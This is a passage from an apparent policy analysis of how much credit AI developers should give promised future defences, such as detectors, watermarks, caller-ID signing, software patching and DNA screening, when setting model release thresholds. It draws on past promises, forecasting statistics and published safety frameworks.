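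Some generators add no watermark, and people who run open-weight models can leave it out. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore argue that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major generators adopt it. The share of AI content that carries a watermark can be a misleading measure of progress, because propagandists can choose generators that add none.

Detection is also difficult when fakes are rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 is fake, and a newsroom wants nine out of ten flags to be right. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 genuine posts. If it wrongly flagged many more, staff would spend most of their time on false alarms and might start ignoring the flags.

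Finally, the organisation that has to install a defence often gains little from it. OpenAI's leaders decided against using its first text watermark mostly because they feared losing customers. Social platforms that joined the C2PA coalition or signed the Munich accord had little to lose by not displaying the labels. Public and charitable funding can pay for defences for a while, but DARPA's programme ended and TrueMedia.org closed while generators were still improving.

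### The cases compared

The table compares the defences on the conditions that seem to matter most. A chokepoint is a place where the defender can stop an item before it does harm. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Defence | Evidence besides the content | Chokepoint | Feedback on mistakes | Who bears most of the loss | Cost of a false alarm | Attacker's margin | Who must adopt it |
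|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors | Little | Usually none | Slow; people must label examples | Viewers and the people imitated | High in news, low at a bank | Wide; one fake may be enough | Any one user |
| Image and video marks | A watermark or signed record | The generator, unless it is open-weight | Slow | Viewers and the people imitated | Moderate to high | Wide; attackers can switch generators | Nearly all generators, and platforms for labels |
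| AI-text detectors | Little | None | Slow; authorship is hard to confirm | Schools and readers | Very high for a student | Wide; rewriting is cheap | Any one user |
| Text watermarks | A watermark | The generator, unless it is open-weight | Slow | Schools and readers | Very high for a student | Wide; rewriting is cheap | Nearly all generators |
| Hate-speech moderation | Account history and user reports | The platform | Fast but disputed | People the posts attack | Moderate | Wide; posting is free | One platform |
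| Bot detection | Timing and network links | The platform | Slow | Other users | Moderate | Varies; botnets need scale | One platform |
| Spam filtering | Sender's identity and reputation | The mail server | Fast, from user reports | Readers, and providers that lose them | Low | Thin | One provider |
| Card-fraud control | Customer's habits, device and location | The bank's approval | Reliable, from customers | Mostly banks and shops | Low | Moderate | Most banks and shops, under shared rules |

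Spam filtering and card-fraud control have an advantage in almost every column. The table has only two successes and seven conditions, so it can't show which condition matters most. Comparisons within one industry are more informative because fewer things differ.

In banking, fraud controls work better on cards than on transfers that victims make themselves. The same bank may handle both, but when a victim makes a transfer, the real customer is there to pass every check. Customers have also borne most of the losses. On social platforms, software is good at finding known child-abuse images and much worse at finding hate speech. Both pass through the platform, but a known image stays the same and nobody has to interpret it. In email, filters spread because each provider could protect its own users. Bill Gates's plan to charge for messages from strangers would have needed senders and receivers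 to cooperate, and it failed.

These comparisons suggest that a defence works best when it relies on evidence that attackers cannot easily change. A spammer can rewrite a message in seconds but needs time to build a good reputation for a new domain. Someone who makes a deepfake controls everything a post-hoc detector can examine. Watermarks add evidence, but the attacker still receives the file and can alter it.

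Card fraud also shows that a detector can be useful even when its target is rare. Most of a bank's flags may be false alarms, but the customer can quickly say whether a charge is genuine. A student whose work is flagged as machine-written has no such quick way to resolve the question. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text detectors, observes that missing a machine-written text does little harm, while a falsely accused author struggles to prove who wrote the text.

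### Text detectors and phishing

The best commercial text detectors don't fit this explanation well. They have no chokepoint and little evidence besides the text, yet in recent tests they recognised almost all unedited chatbot writing and hardly ever flagged human writing. They have two advantages that the table doesn't show. Paying customers fund regular updates, and many people who paste in a chatbot's answer don't try to disguise it, so the text alone can be enough to identify it.

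If this is right, detectors should do much worse against people who try to evade them, and they often but not always do. In separate tests, Pangram caught at least 95% of the texts altered by one rewriting tool and less than 4% of those altered by another. A company that keeps collecting examples can apparently catch up with a particular tool, so detectors don't inevitably get worse.

Phishing has to pass the same mail servers, sender checks and filters as other spam, but enough of it still gets through to cause serious losses. The main difference is that each success is worth more to the attacker. If a stolen password is worth 25 times as much as a sale of pills, and costs and response rates are the same, a phisher can make as much money when filters let through only one twenty-fifth as many messages. A filter good enough to ruin the pill seller may therefore leave the phisher with a profit.

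Phishers can also send small batches of messages written for particular people, so the first victim's report protects hardly anyone else. Language models make this easier and so weaken the rapid feedback that helped email providers control mass spam. Mail still passes through the providers' servers, and they still have evidence about senders, but a phisher who takes over a real colleague's account also gains that colleague's good reputation.

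## How often promised countermeasures arrive on time

A developer can use *reference-class forecasting* to judge a promise of better detection. They collect similar promises from the past and use the share that came true on time as a first estimate. They then adjust that estimate for what sets the new promise apart, such as who is building the detector, how much money the builders have, whether an early version works, or whether there is a finished product that companies just need to install.

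### Why past cases come first

People who plan a task tend to imagine it going smoothly and to ignore how long similar tasks took them. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6 days. About 30% finished by the date they had thought most likely. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to relate their experience of earlier assignments to the new one.

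Professionals also underestimate how long projects will take and how much they will cost. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects. On average they cost 27% more than planned, but one in six went over budget by about 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 large projects of many kinds met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

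Flyvbjerg thinks some planners deliberately promise too much to get a project approved. A company that wants to release a worrying model has a similar motive to be optimistic about defences. But his figures are only a rough guide here, because a bridge or a payroll system doesn't have to work against opponents who adapt to it.

### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let artists, writers and other owners tell the company which works were theirs and whether it could train models on them. Website owners could already ask OpenAI's software not to collect their pages. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), OpenAI conceded that this was an incomplete solution, because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears, and other people quote, remix and repost it. Media Manager would therefore have to identify copyrighted text,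 images, audio and video across many sources, which OpenAI expected to require "cutting-edge machine learning research". The company aimed "to have the tool in place by 2025".

Some creators objected immediately. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a musician who complained that an opt-out ignored the work OpenAI had already collected. So even if Media Manager had arrived on time, it would have solved only part of the problem.

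OpenAI's opt-out tool had not appeared when 2025 began, BGR (2025) and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that week. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) reports that a former OpenAI employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority," and couldn't remember anyone working on it. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the tool was not late mainly because the research was difficult.

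Even if "by 2025" is read generously to mean some time during that year, OpenAI was still dealing with copyright owners case by case when it launched its video generator Sora 2 that autumn. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that the company refused blanket requests covering all of an artist's or studio's works. Those requests concerned the videos that Sora produced, so they are only indirect evidence about a tool for training data.

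### Caller-ID authentication in the United States

Robocalls are automated phone calls, many of them scams. Callers often "spoof" the number on the recipient's screen so that the call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour. The US phone industry developed STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures, to expose this. The phone company that places a call on an internet-based network attaches a signed record containing the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and their right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it vouches for neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

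The US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2020), had proposed making the system compulsory if major phone companies didn't adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019. It then ordered phone companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC predicted that widespread use would make spoofing less effective, help law enforcement trace spoofers and let phone companies identify spoofed calls before they reached anyone.

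The FCC extended the deadline to June 2023 for small companies, defined as those with up to 100,000 lines. It later moved the deadline up to June 2022 for small companies without their own network facilities, because it found that they were likely sources of illegal robocalls. Companies that couldn't obtain the credentials for signing calls received an open-ended extension.

Robocalls did not fall much after the deadline. The call-blocking company YouMail counted 45.9 billion in 2020, according to Fortune (2021), though the pandemic reduced calls for part of that year. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts the annual total for the following five years at about 50 to 55 billion. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives 48.7 billion for the previous 12 months, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022.

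These totals measure the system's effect only crudely. They include lawful calls (scams made up only about 48% of robocalls in February 2021), and nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without signatures. But two industry groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), also told the FCC that illegal robocalls remained "persistently high" despite widespread deployment.

Many calls arrive without a signature even though many phone companies participate in STIR/SHAKEN. More than 1,900 companies participated in 2025, according to STI-GA (2026), the body that governs the system. Yet only 44.4% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company that December, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. The share had risen to 54.8% by August 2026, the highest so far, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).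 TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects these figures from its customers, so they may not represent the whole country.

Much of the gap comes from old equipment. The system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older network can lose its signature. TNS (2026), another company that sells robocall protection, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest phone companies was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. A scammer can choose to call through a small company that has not upgraded.

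A signature's reliability also depends on how honest and careful the signing company is. In TransNexus' August data, calls with lower grades were more likely to be robocalls, at 1.6% for A, 3.8% for B and 7.8% for C. But because A is by far the most common grade, about 40% of graded robocalls had an A. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of those calls.

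Removing careless companies has proved difficult. After the FCC removed many companies from its database of those allowed to send calls, STI-GA looked for any that should also lose the right to sign calls. It identified 52 candidates but removed only a few, partly because a company may also be registered under the name of an owner or affiliate.

Whether the promise was kept depends on how it is defined. In 2022 the FCC assessed only whether the system could authenticate a caller's number, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). It found the technology effective, according to Mintz's *Commission Submits Stir/Shaken Report to Congress, Finds the Technology Effective*. In 2025 the FCC asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegal calls. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposed stricter rules for awarding grades and an end to the remaining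 extensions. In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), Trusty said that adherence had "at times been inconsistent, producing uneven results".

### Audits of pledges without a firm deadline

Auditors can check whether companies have acted on a pledge even when it has no date. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using information the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, and two researchers scored every company on each. The two agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest with their colleagues.

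The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items, the most of any company. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, met four. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, but half of the companies made no image, video or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that made such models averaged about 84%.

Even 84% measures disclosure rather than protection. OpenAI received full marks more than a year before it added an invisible watermark. Some scores may also be too low, such as the 17% average for protecting model weights from theft, because a company can have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

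The Munich accord on election deepfakes at least had a natural end point, because *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) tied it to that year's elections. In February 2025, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the results of the accord, which by then had 27 signatories. The review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), drew on three opportunities for the companies to report progress: a US senator's letter, an update on the accord's website and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% of the companies answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other two.

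Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. This is the share they wrote about, not necessarily the share they kept, and the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted their claims without checking them. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The figure is also poor evidence that companies broke the other third, because the Brennan Center gave a company that sent no report the same rating as one that had done nothing. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings.

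### Ten dated promises

The table below includes a promise if a company, government or industry group publicly named a technical defence, gave a date or period for it, and intended people to use it outside the laboratory. Legal deadlines count. The table uses the first date announced, so an extension counts as a delay. These rules exclude the White House commitments and DARPA's detection programmes because they set no delivery date. They also exclude hiring targets, such as Facebook's plan to expand its review staff in 2018, because hiring is not a technical defence.

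| Promise | First date | In place by then? | Effective in use? | Widely adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates: spam "solved" | January 2006 | No | Yes, later | Yes, later |
| EU: strong authentication for online card payments | September 2019 | No | Yes, probably | Yes |
| FCC: caller-ID authentication | June 2021 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Munich accord: defences against election deepfakes | End of 2024 | Partly | Not shown | Partly |
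| OpenAI: Media Manager | Start of 2025 | No | No | No |
| EU: machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2026 | Partly | Too early | Too early |
| Anthropic: internal search for jailbreaks | January 2027 | Yes, in October 2026 | Yes, by its own test | Needs only Anthropic |
| California: large platforms display provenance data | January 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
| EU: interoperable detection of marks | February 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
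| Mark Zuckerberg: AI that grasps some nuances of hate speech | April 2028 | Not yet due | – | – |

Some entries require judgement. Gates gets credit for filters that mostly used methods other than the ones he favoured. Strong authentication is one of the clearer successes against card fraud, but it was more than a year late because European regulators delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. The EU's marking rule counts as partly in place because older generators have a grace period.

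### From counts to an estimate

Anthropic's goal is the only one of the seven completed or overdue promises that was fully in place by its first date. The raw rate is one in seven, or 14%, but such a small sample could easily have produced no successes or three. A standard correction for *k* successes in *n* cases is:

estimated chance of success = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any cases are known, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases, it gives 50%, and the real cases matter more as they accumulate. For one success in seven, the estimate is 2/9, or 22%.

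| What counts as a success | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in place by the first date | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Fully in place by the first date or later | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Effective in use | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Widely adopted where needed | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The last two rows leave out the EU's marking rule because it is too early to judge. The second row also counts spam filtering and strong authentication, which arrived late, and this doubles the estimate. If the three partly fulfilled promises counted as on time, the first row's estimate would be 56%. A developer therefore has to decide what it needs from a defence before it can use any of these numbers. If it plans to release a model in six months, a defence that takes two years to work well counts as a failure.

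The sample is also too small for a precise answer. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate of on-time delivery is between 5% and 47%. That is enough to reject a plan that assumes countermeasures will normally arrive on time, but not enough to tell whether the chance is one in ten or one in three.

The closest published figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues' 53% measures disclosed action on pledges with no deadline, and the Brennan Center's 66.4% measures reporting. Flyvbjerg's 8.5% covers projects that finished both on time and within budget. Replacing Laplace's starting estimate of 50% with 8.5%, while still giving it the weight of two cases, would yield 13% from the same seven promises.

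### How the estimate could be wrong

The table may leave out successes because failures are easier to remember. People still quote Gates's forecast, but few would remember it if spam had disappeared in 2006. Card networks also set dates for the change in liability that came with chip cards, but the table omits them. Software companies deliver routine security updates every month, and no one records them as kept promises. If the table has missed four successes that arrived on time and no failures, the count becomes five of 11 and the estimate rises to 46%.

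Including Anthropic's goal biases the estimate in the other direction. Its 2027 deadline hasn't passed, and a promise can be counted before its deadline only if it has already been met, so other promises for 2027 can't yet be counted as failures. Without Anthropic's goal, the count is zero of six and the estimate falls to 13%. The lower figure may also be a better estimate for promises about other people's defences, because Anthropic could meet its goal with its own staff, whereas most of the other promises needed many organisations to act.

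The cases are not independent either. The Munich accord and the EU's marking rule rely on the same watermarks and metadata from many of the same companies, so one technical or commercial problem could hold back both. Counting them as a single case barely changes the estimate, to 25%, but leaves even less evidence to support it. The range of 5% to 47% is therefore too narrow.

A more fundamental objection is that defenders now have AI too, so the old cases may be a poor guide to new ones. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest that some defensive work has become much faster, and a forecaster could reasonably raise the estimated chance that a defence will arrive on time if its main obstacle is finding or fixing faulty code. But slow engineering doesn't explain most of the delays in the table. Small phone companies kept old networks, a former OpenAI employee doubted that Media Manager was a priority,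 and European regulators gave shops and banks more time. Open-source projects also had too few people to fix the flaws that AI had found.

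## How much credit a future defence deserves in a release threshold

A defence that arrives on time still reduces harm only if people install it and attackers can't get around it. A developer that wants to give it credit therefore has to estimate adoption and evasion as well as the delivery date. It also needs a rule for when a forecast may count at all, and the published frameworks offer little help with that.

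### What the frameworks count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes outside defences into account at several points, but only as they exist now. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm would be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists, so an existing remedy can keep a slower harm off the list. Another is that people could not already cause the same harm with the tools of, for example, 2021. This sets a baseline for what attackers could do without the model, but not for how well defenders would cope. When describing the risk from new biological weapons, OpenAI mentions "few available societal safeguards". It placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity partly because the model can break into many of what OpenAI's announcement calls "well-protected systems", which presumably means systems as their owners protect them now.

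OpenAI's rules for approving a release neither allow nor forbid credit for a defence that is expected next year. The company plans to help build outside defences, and its guidelines include contributing to better cyberdefence tools for a High cyber model and to pandemic preparedness for a Critical biological model. But it doesn't credit this work with any reduction in risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. An assessor who counted on better patching without saying so would therefore not clearly break a rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the rewrite it announced in August is a chance to specify whether future defences can count.

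The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy relies on measures already in place. Each Risk Report covers the safeguards that Anthropic has implemented by a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication, and discusses how well they work. A report may also describe safeguards that Anthropic will introduce "shortly", but the company must then act as described or report that it hasn't. These are all Anthropic's own safeguards, and the policy has no rule on defences that other people may build later. It also has no equivalent of the 2024 remark that Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defence to improve enough. However, a report can include any other consideration "material to our risk analysis", which is broad enough to include a forecast of such defences.

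Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are about outcomes. For models that could help people with basic training make known types of biological weapon, a developer should make a strong case that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A good outside defence could in principle support that case, although Anthropic expects the case to depend on restricting the model and preventing theft of the weights. Meta's test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, could also take outside defences into account, but the wording leaves unclear whether a defence that blocks the scenario must already exist.

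OpenAI and Anthropic have set conditions for taking into account a rival's release of an equally dangerous model. Neither has set any for using a forecast of better defences, though such a forecast could lower a risk estimate just as much. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic must publish how it compares with competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. If a rival's release plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

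### The case for counting future defences

OpenAI treats its tests of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. An assessor who accounts for future improvements in attack but not in defence will overestimate the risk wherever defenders improve too, as banks and email providers have. Overestimates keep a useful model from people who would do no harm with it.

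An assessor can count only the defences that already work without assuming that defences will never change. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a defence that starts working in March can lower the risk estimate by September without anyone having to forecast it. The estimate will sometimes be too high for a few months, but when the possible harm is thousands of deaths, that is better than an estimate that is too low.

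A second argument is that restrictions can't last. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She compares the second kind to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She would use the adaptation buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan how to recover from a major attack, and much of this work doesn't involve AI.

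In their work on societal adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. As alternatives, they propose measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

These are good reasons to start defensive work early but weaker reasons to lower a risk estimate. How much safer people are at the end of a buffer period depends on what they did during it. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would succeed if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

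Some developers make a related argument, that rivals will soon have the same capability anyway. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but a rival's model only changes how much harm this release adds, not whether anybody's defences work. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, and misuse causes the same harm every month once either model is out. Over the next two years, the rival's model alone would lead to 18 months of harm, and releasing now would raise that to 24, a third more. Releasing now would also give defenders six fewer months to prepare, which may make the later months worse. And if every developer reasons this way, they may all release early even though none of them would have gone first.

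Finally, defenders need to use a model to prepare for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A developer can give defenders access without a general release, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. This works for large software companies and banks, but a developer is unlikely to vet small hospitals and volunteer programmers one by one, so they would depend on suppliers who have access.

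### The case against

The company forecasting how well a future defence will work usually wants to release the model. Its own safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of compute. Other people's defences cost the company nothing, so it has an incentive to be optimistic about them.

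Someone other than the developer could make the forecast. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, but it requires external review only in limited circumstances, mainly when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information. An independent forecaster would have no motive to exaggerate but could still be wrong, like the students who underestimated how long their theses would take even though they had nothing to sell.

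Giving credit for a future defence can also discourage people from building it. If a forecast of better detection is enough to justify a release, the developer has less reason to pay for a detector or add its own safeguard. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

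If outside defences never count towards a release threshold, a developer gets no closer to a release by funding them, however well they work. If they counted only once they had proved themselves, the developer would benefit from helping to build them but not from merely predicting them.

The argument from irreversibility is harder to answer. If patching is slower than expected, a company that hosts its own model can tighten the filters or withdraw access, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Toner also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, so a forecast that was right at release could be wrong a year later. Supporters of open release can reply that delay does lasting damage too, since defenders without access may suffer attacks they could have prevented. But a developer that delays can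 still release the weights whenever the evidence changes.

### Calculating the credit

The size of the credit depends on three estimates:

credit = *p* × *a* × *e*

The credit a future defence deserves is *p* × *a* × *e*, where *p* is the chance that it arrives in time, *a* is the share of targets that adopt it, and *e* is the share of attacks on those targets that it stops once attackers have adapted. With values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the credit is 21%, so 79% of the risk remains. A developer that assumed 90% credit would expect 10% to remain and would understate the remaining risk almost eightfold. For the credit to reach 90% with three equal values, each would have to be about 97%.

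This treats the defence as if it were there from the first day. Multiplying the credit by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of the total harm that would occur before the defence arrives, corrects for this. In the table, the developer looks two years ahead and the defence, if it comes in time, takes six months.

| Assumptions | Credit | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer simply assumes 90% | 90% | 10% |
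| *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7, no early harm | 21% | 79% |
| The same, with harm spread evenly over two years | 16% | 84% |
| The same, with 60% of the harm in the first six months | 8% | 92% |
| No early harm, but *p* = 0.22 | 9% | 91% |

The last row uses the chance of on-time delivery estimated from the seven dated promises, and that estimate is very uncertain. Early harm could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because attackers have the most to gain before owners repair their systems.

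People who promise a defence rarely publish a value for *p*. When Anthropic set its goal for finding jailbreaks, it reported "moderate confidence" of success and warned that research progress is hard to predict. Anthropic was more candid than most, but a reader could take "moderate confidence" to mean anything from 40% to 80%.

The 79% average also combines two different outcomes. At *p* = 0.5, there is an even chance that the defence doesn't arrive and all of the risk remains, and an even chance that it arrives and 58% remains. A developer that could not accept the full risk shouldn't be reassured by the average.

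### When multiplying misleads

The formula is correct only if the assessor estimates *a* on the assumption that the defence has arrived, and *e* on the assumption that targets have adopted it. Multiplying three general averages can give the wrong answer, because the same causes often affect all three. Suppose there is an even chance that a government funds a defence properly. With funding, the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8; without it, they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are again 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to 21%, but the true credit is 30% because the high values occur together. Multiplying averages can also overstate the credit. A defence that nearly everyone uses gives attackers more reason to study it, so *e* may fall as *a* rises.

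Attackers can also choose their targets. If 60% of organisations install a defence and half of the attacks it stops succeed against somebody else instead, the credit falls from 21% to about 10%. But some targets matter more than others. If the 60% include the power companies and hospitals where 90% of the harm would occur, the assessor should use 0.9 for *a*, and the credit rises to 32%. The credit should depend on the share of possible harm the defence covers, which may differ from the share of organisations that install it.

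The calculation misleads most when a single success is enough for a catastrophe. If attackers make ten attempts that would all succeed without the defence, a defence with an independent 70% chance of stopping each one will stop seven on average, but there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Stopping seven in ten is a big improvement when the harm is a stolen password, but it hardly helps when the harm is a pandemic.

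### Four rules applied to software patching

A developer could give future defences no credit, discount their credit using the formula, count only effects already measured in use, or delay releasing the model until defenders reach a milestone. The last option extends an *if-then commitment*, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. These commitments usually concern the developer's own safeguards, but the condition could be a defence that other people run.

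Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Its developer scores the risk of publishing the weights at 100 if nobody's defences improve, and won't accept a score above 50. Open-source maintainers had patched 14% of reported flaws by late May 2026. For the third rule, suppose that figure applies here and that 60% of users had installed those patches.

| Rule | Basis for the estimate | Risk score | Release now? |
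|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | Defences stay as they are | 100 | No |
| Discounted credit | The forecast above, with harm spread evenly | 84 | No |
| Measured credit | 14% patched, 60% of users installed | 92 | No |
| Milestone | 90% patched, 80% of users installed | 28 | Only once both are measured |

The first three rules lead to the same decision here, but a developer that assumed 90% credit would have released the model with a score of 10. The rules differ more in how easily someone can misuse them.

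Giving future defences no credit is the simplest rule and the hardest to manipulate. It works well for a single decision, but a developer that never updated its assessment of current defences would keep restricting a model long after people had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

Discounted credit uses the most information, but small changes to the guesses can reverse the decision. If the developer raises *p*, *a* and *e* to 0.8 each and ignores early harm, the credit becomes 51% and the score falls to 49, just low enough for release. None of the three values would seem obviously unreasonable, so a developer using this rule should publish each one with the evidence for it. Developers already write this way about other risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*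 (2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, according to the paper, these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence, though it expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. A release document could treat outside defences in the same way.

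Measured credit replaces the forecast with a count of patches, which should include only those that have been installed, not all that have been published. Even that count covers only flaws that defenders found, and attackers may find others. But a wrong count is easier to correct than a wrong forecast, because outsiders can repeat the count.

A milestone gives the developer a reason to speed up the repairs, since it can't release the model until they are done. The developer also doesn't have to guess when the defence will arrive. But it doesn't control the maintainers who do the patching. If they never get past 70%, the developer could wait indefinitely while a less careful rival releases a similar model.

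Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its original pause commitment shows how hard it is to keep such a promise under competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made later cooperation between developers harder, though he credits it for admitting the change. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, objected that if the pledge had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that into it from the start.

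The commenter's point suggests that a developer can make a milestone more durable by deciding in advance what it will do if a rival releases a similar model first, and publishing that decision with the milestone. OpenAI's three conditions for loosening its safeguards would be a reasonable starting point. Without such a clause, the developer will have to rewrite the rule when it has the most to gain from weakening it.

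### Screening of DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Toner lists wider screening as one way to use the adaptation buffer for biological misuse, though she stresses that she is not an expert in the field. She thinks this buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

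An organisation that installs a patch protects itself even if its neighbour doesn't, but screening DNA orders protects people only if attackers can't find a supplier that doesn't screen. If companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker who knows this will go to one of the others, so 0.9 would be far too high a value for *a*. Some attackers may also have ways to get DNA without ordering it.

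For the same reason, a forecast that a new law will make screening universal deserves almost no credit until the law is in force and suppliers are obeying it. Credit based on measurement is more practical, because authorised testers can place trial orders and count how many the suppliers stop. A milestone could require that every supplier serving a region screens its orders and that independent tests show at least 99% of dangerous orders are stopped. At a 99% rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have almost a 10% chance of getting at least one order through. A developer whose model could help with the rest of the work would therefore need safeguards of its own even after suppliers reached the milestone.
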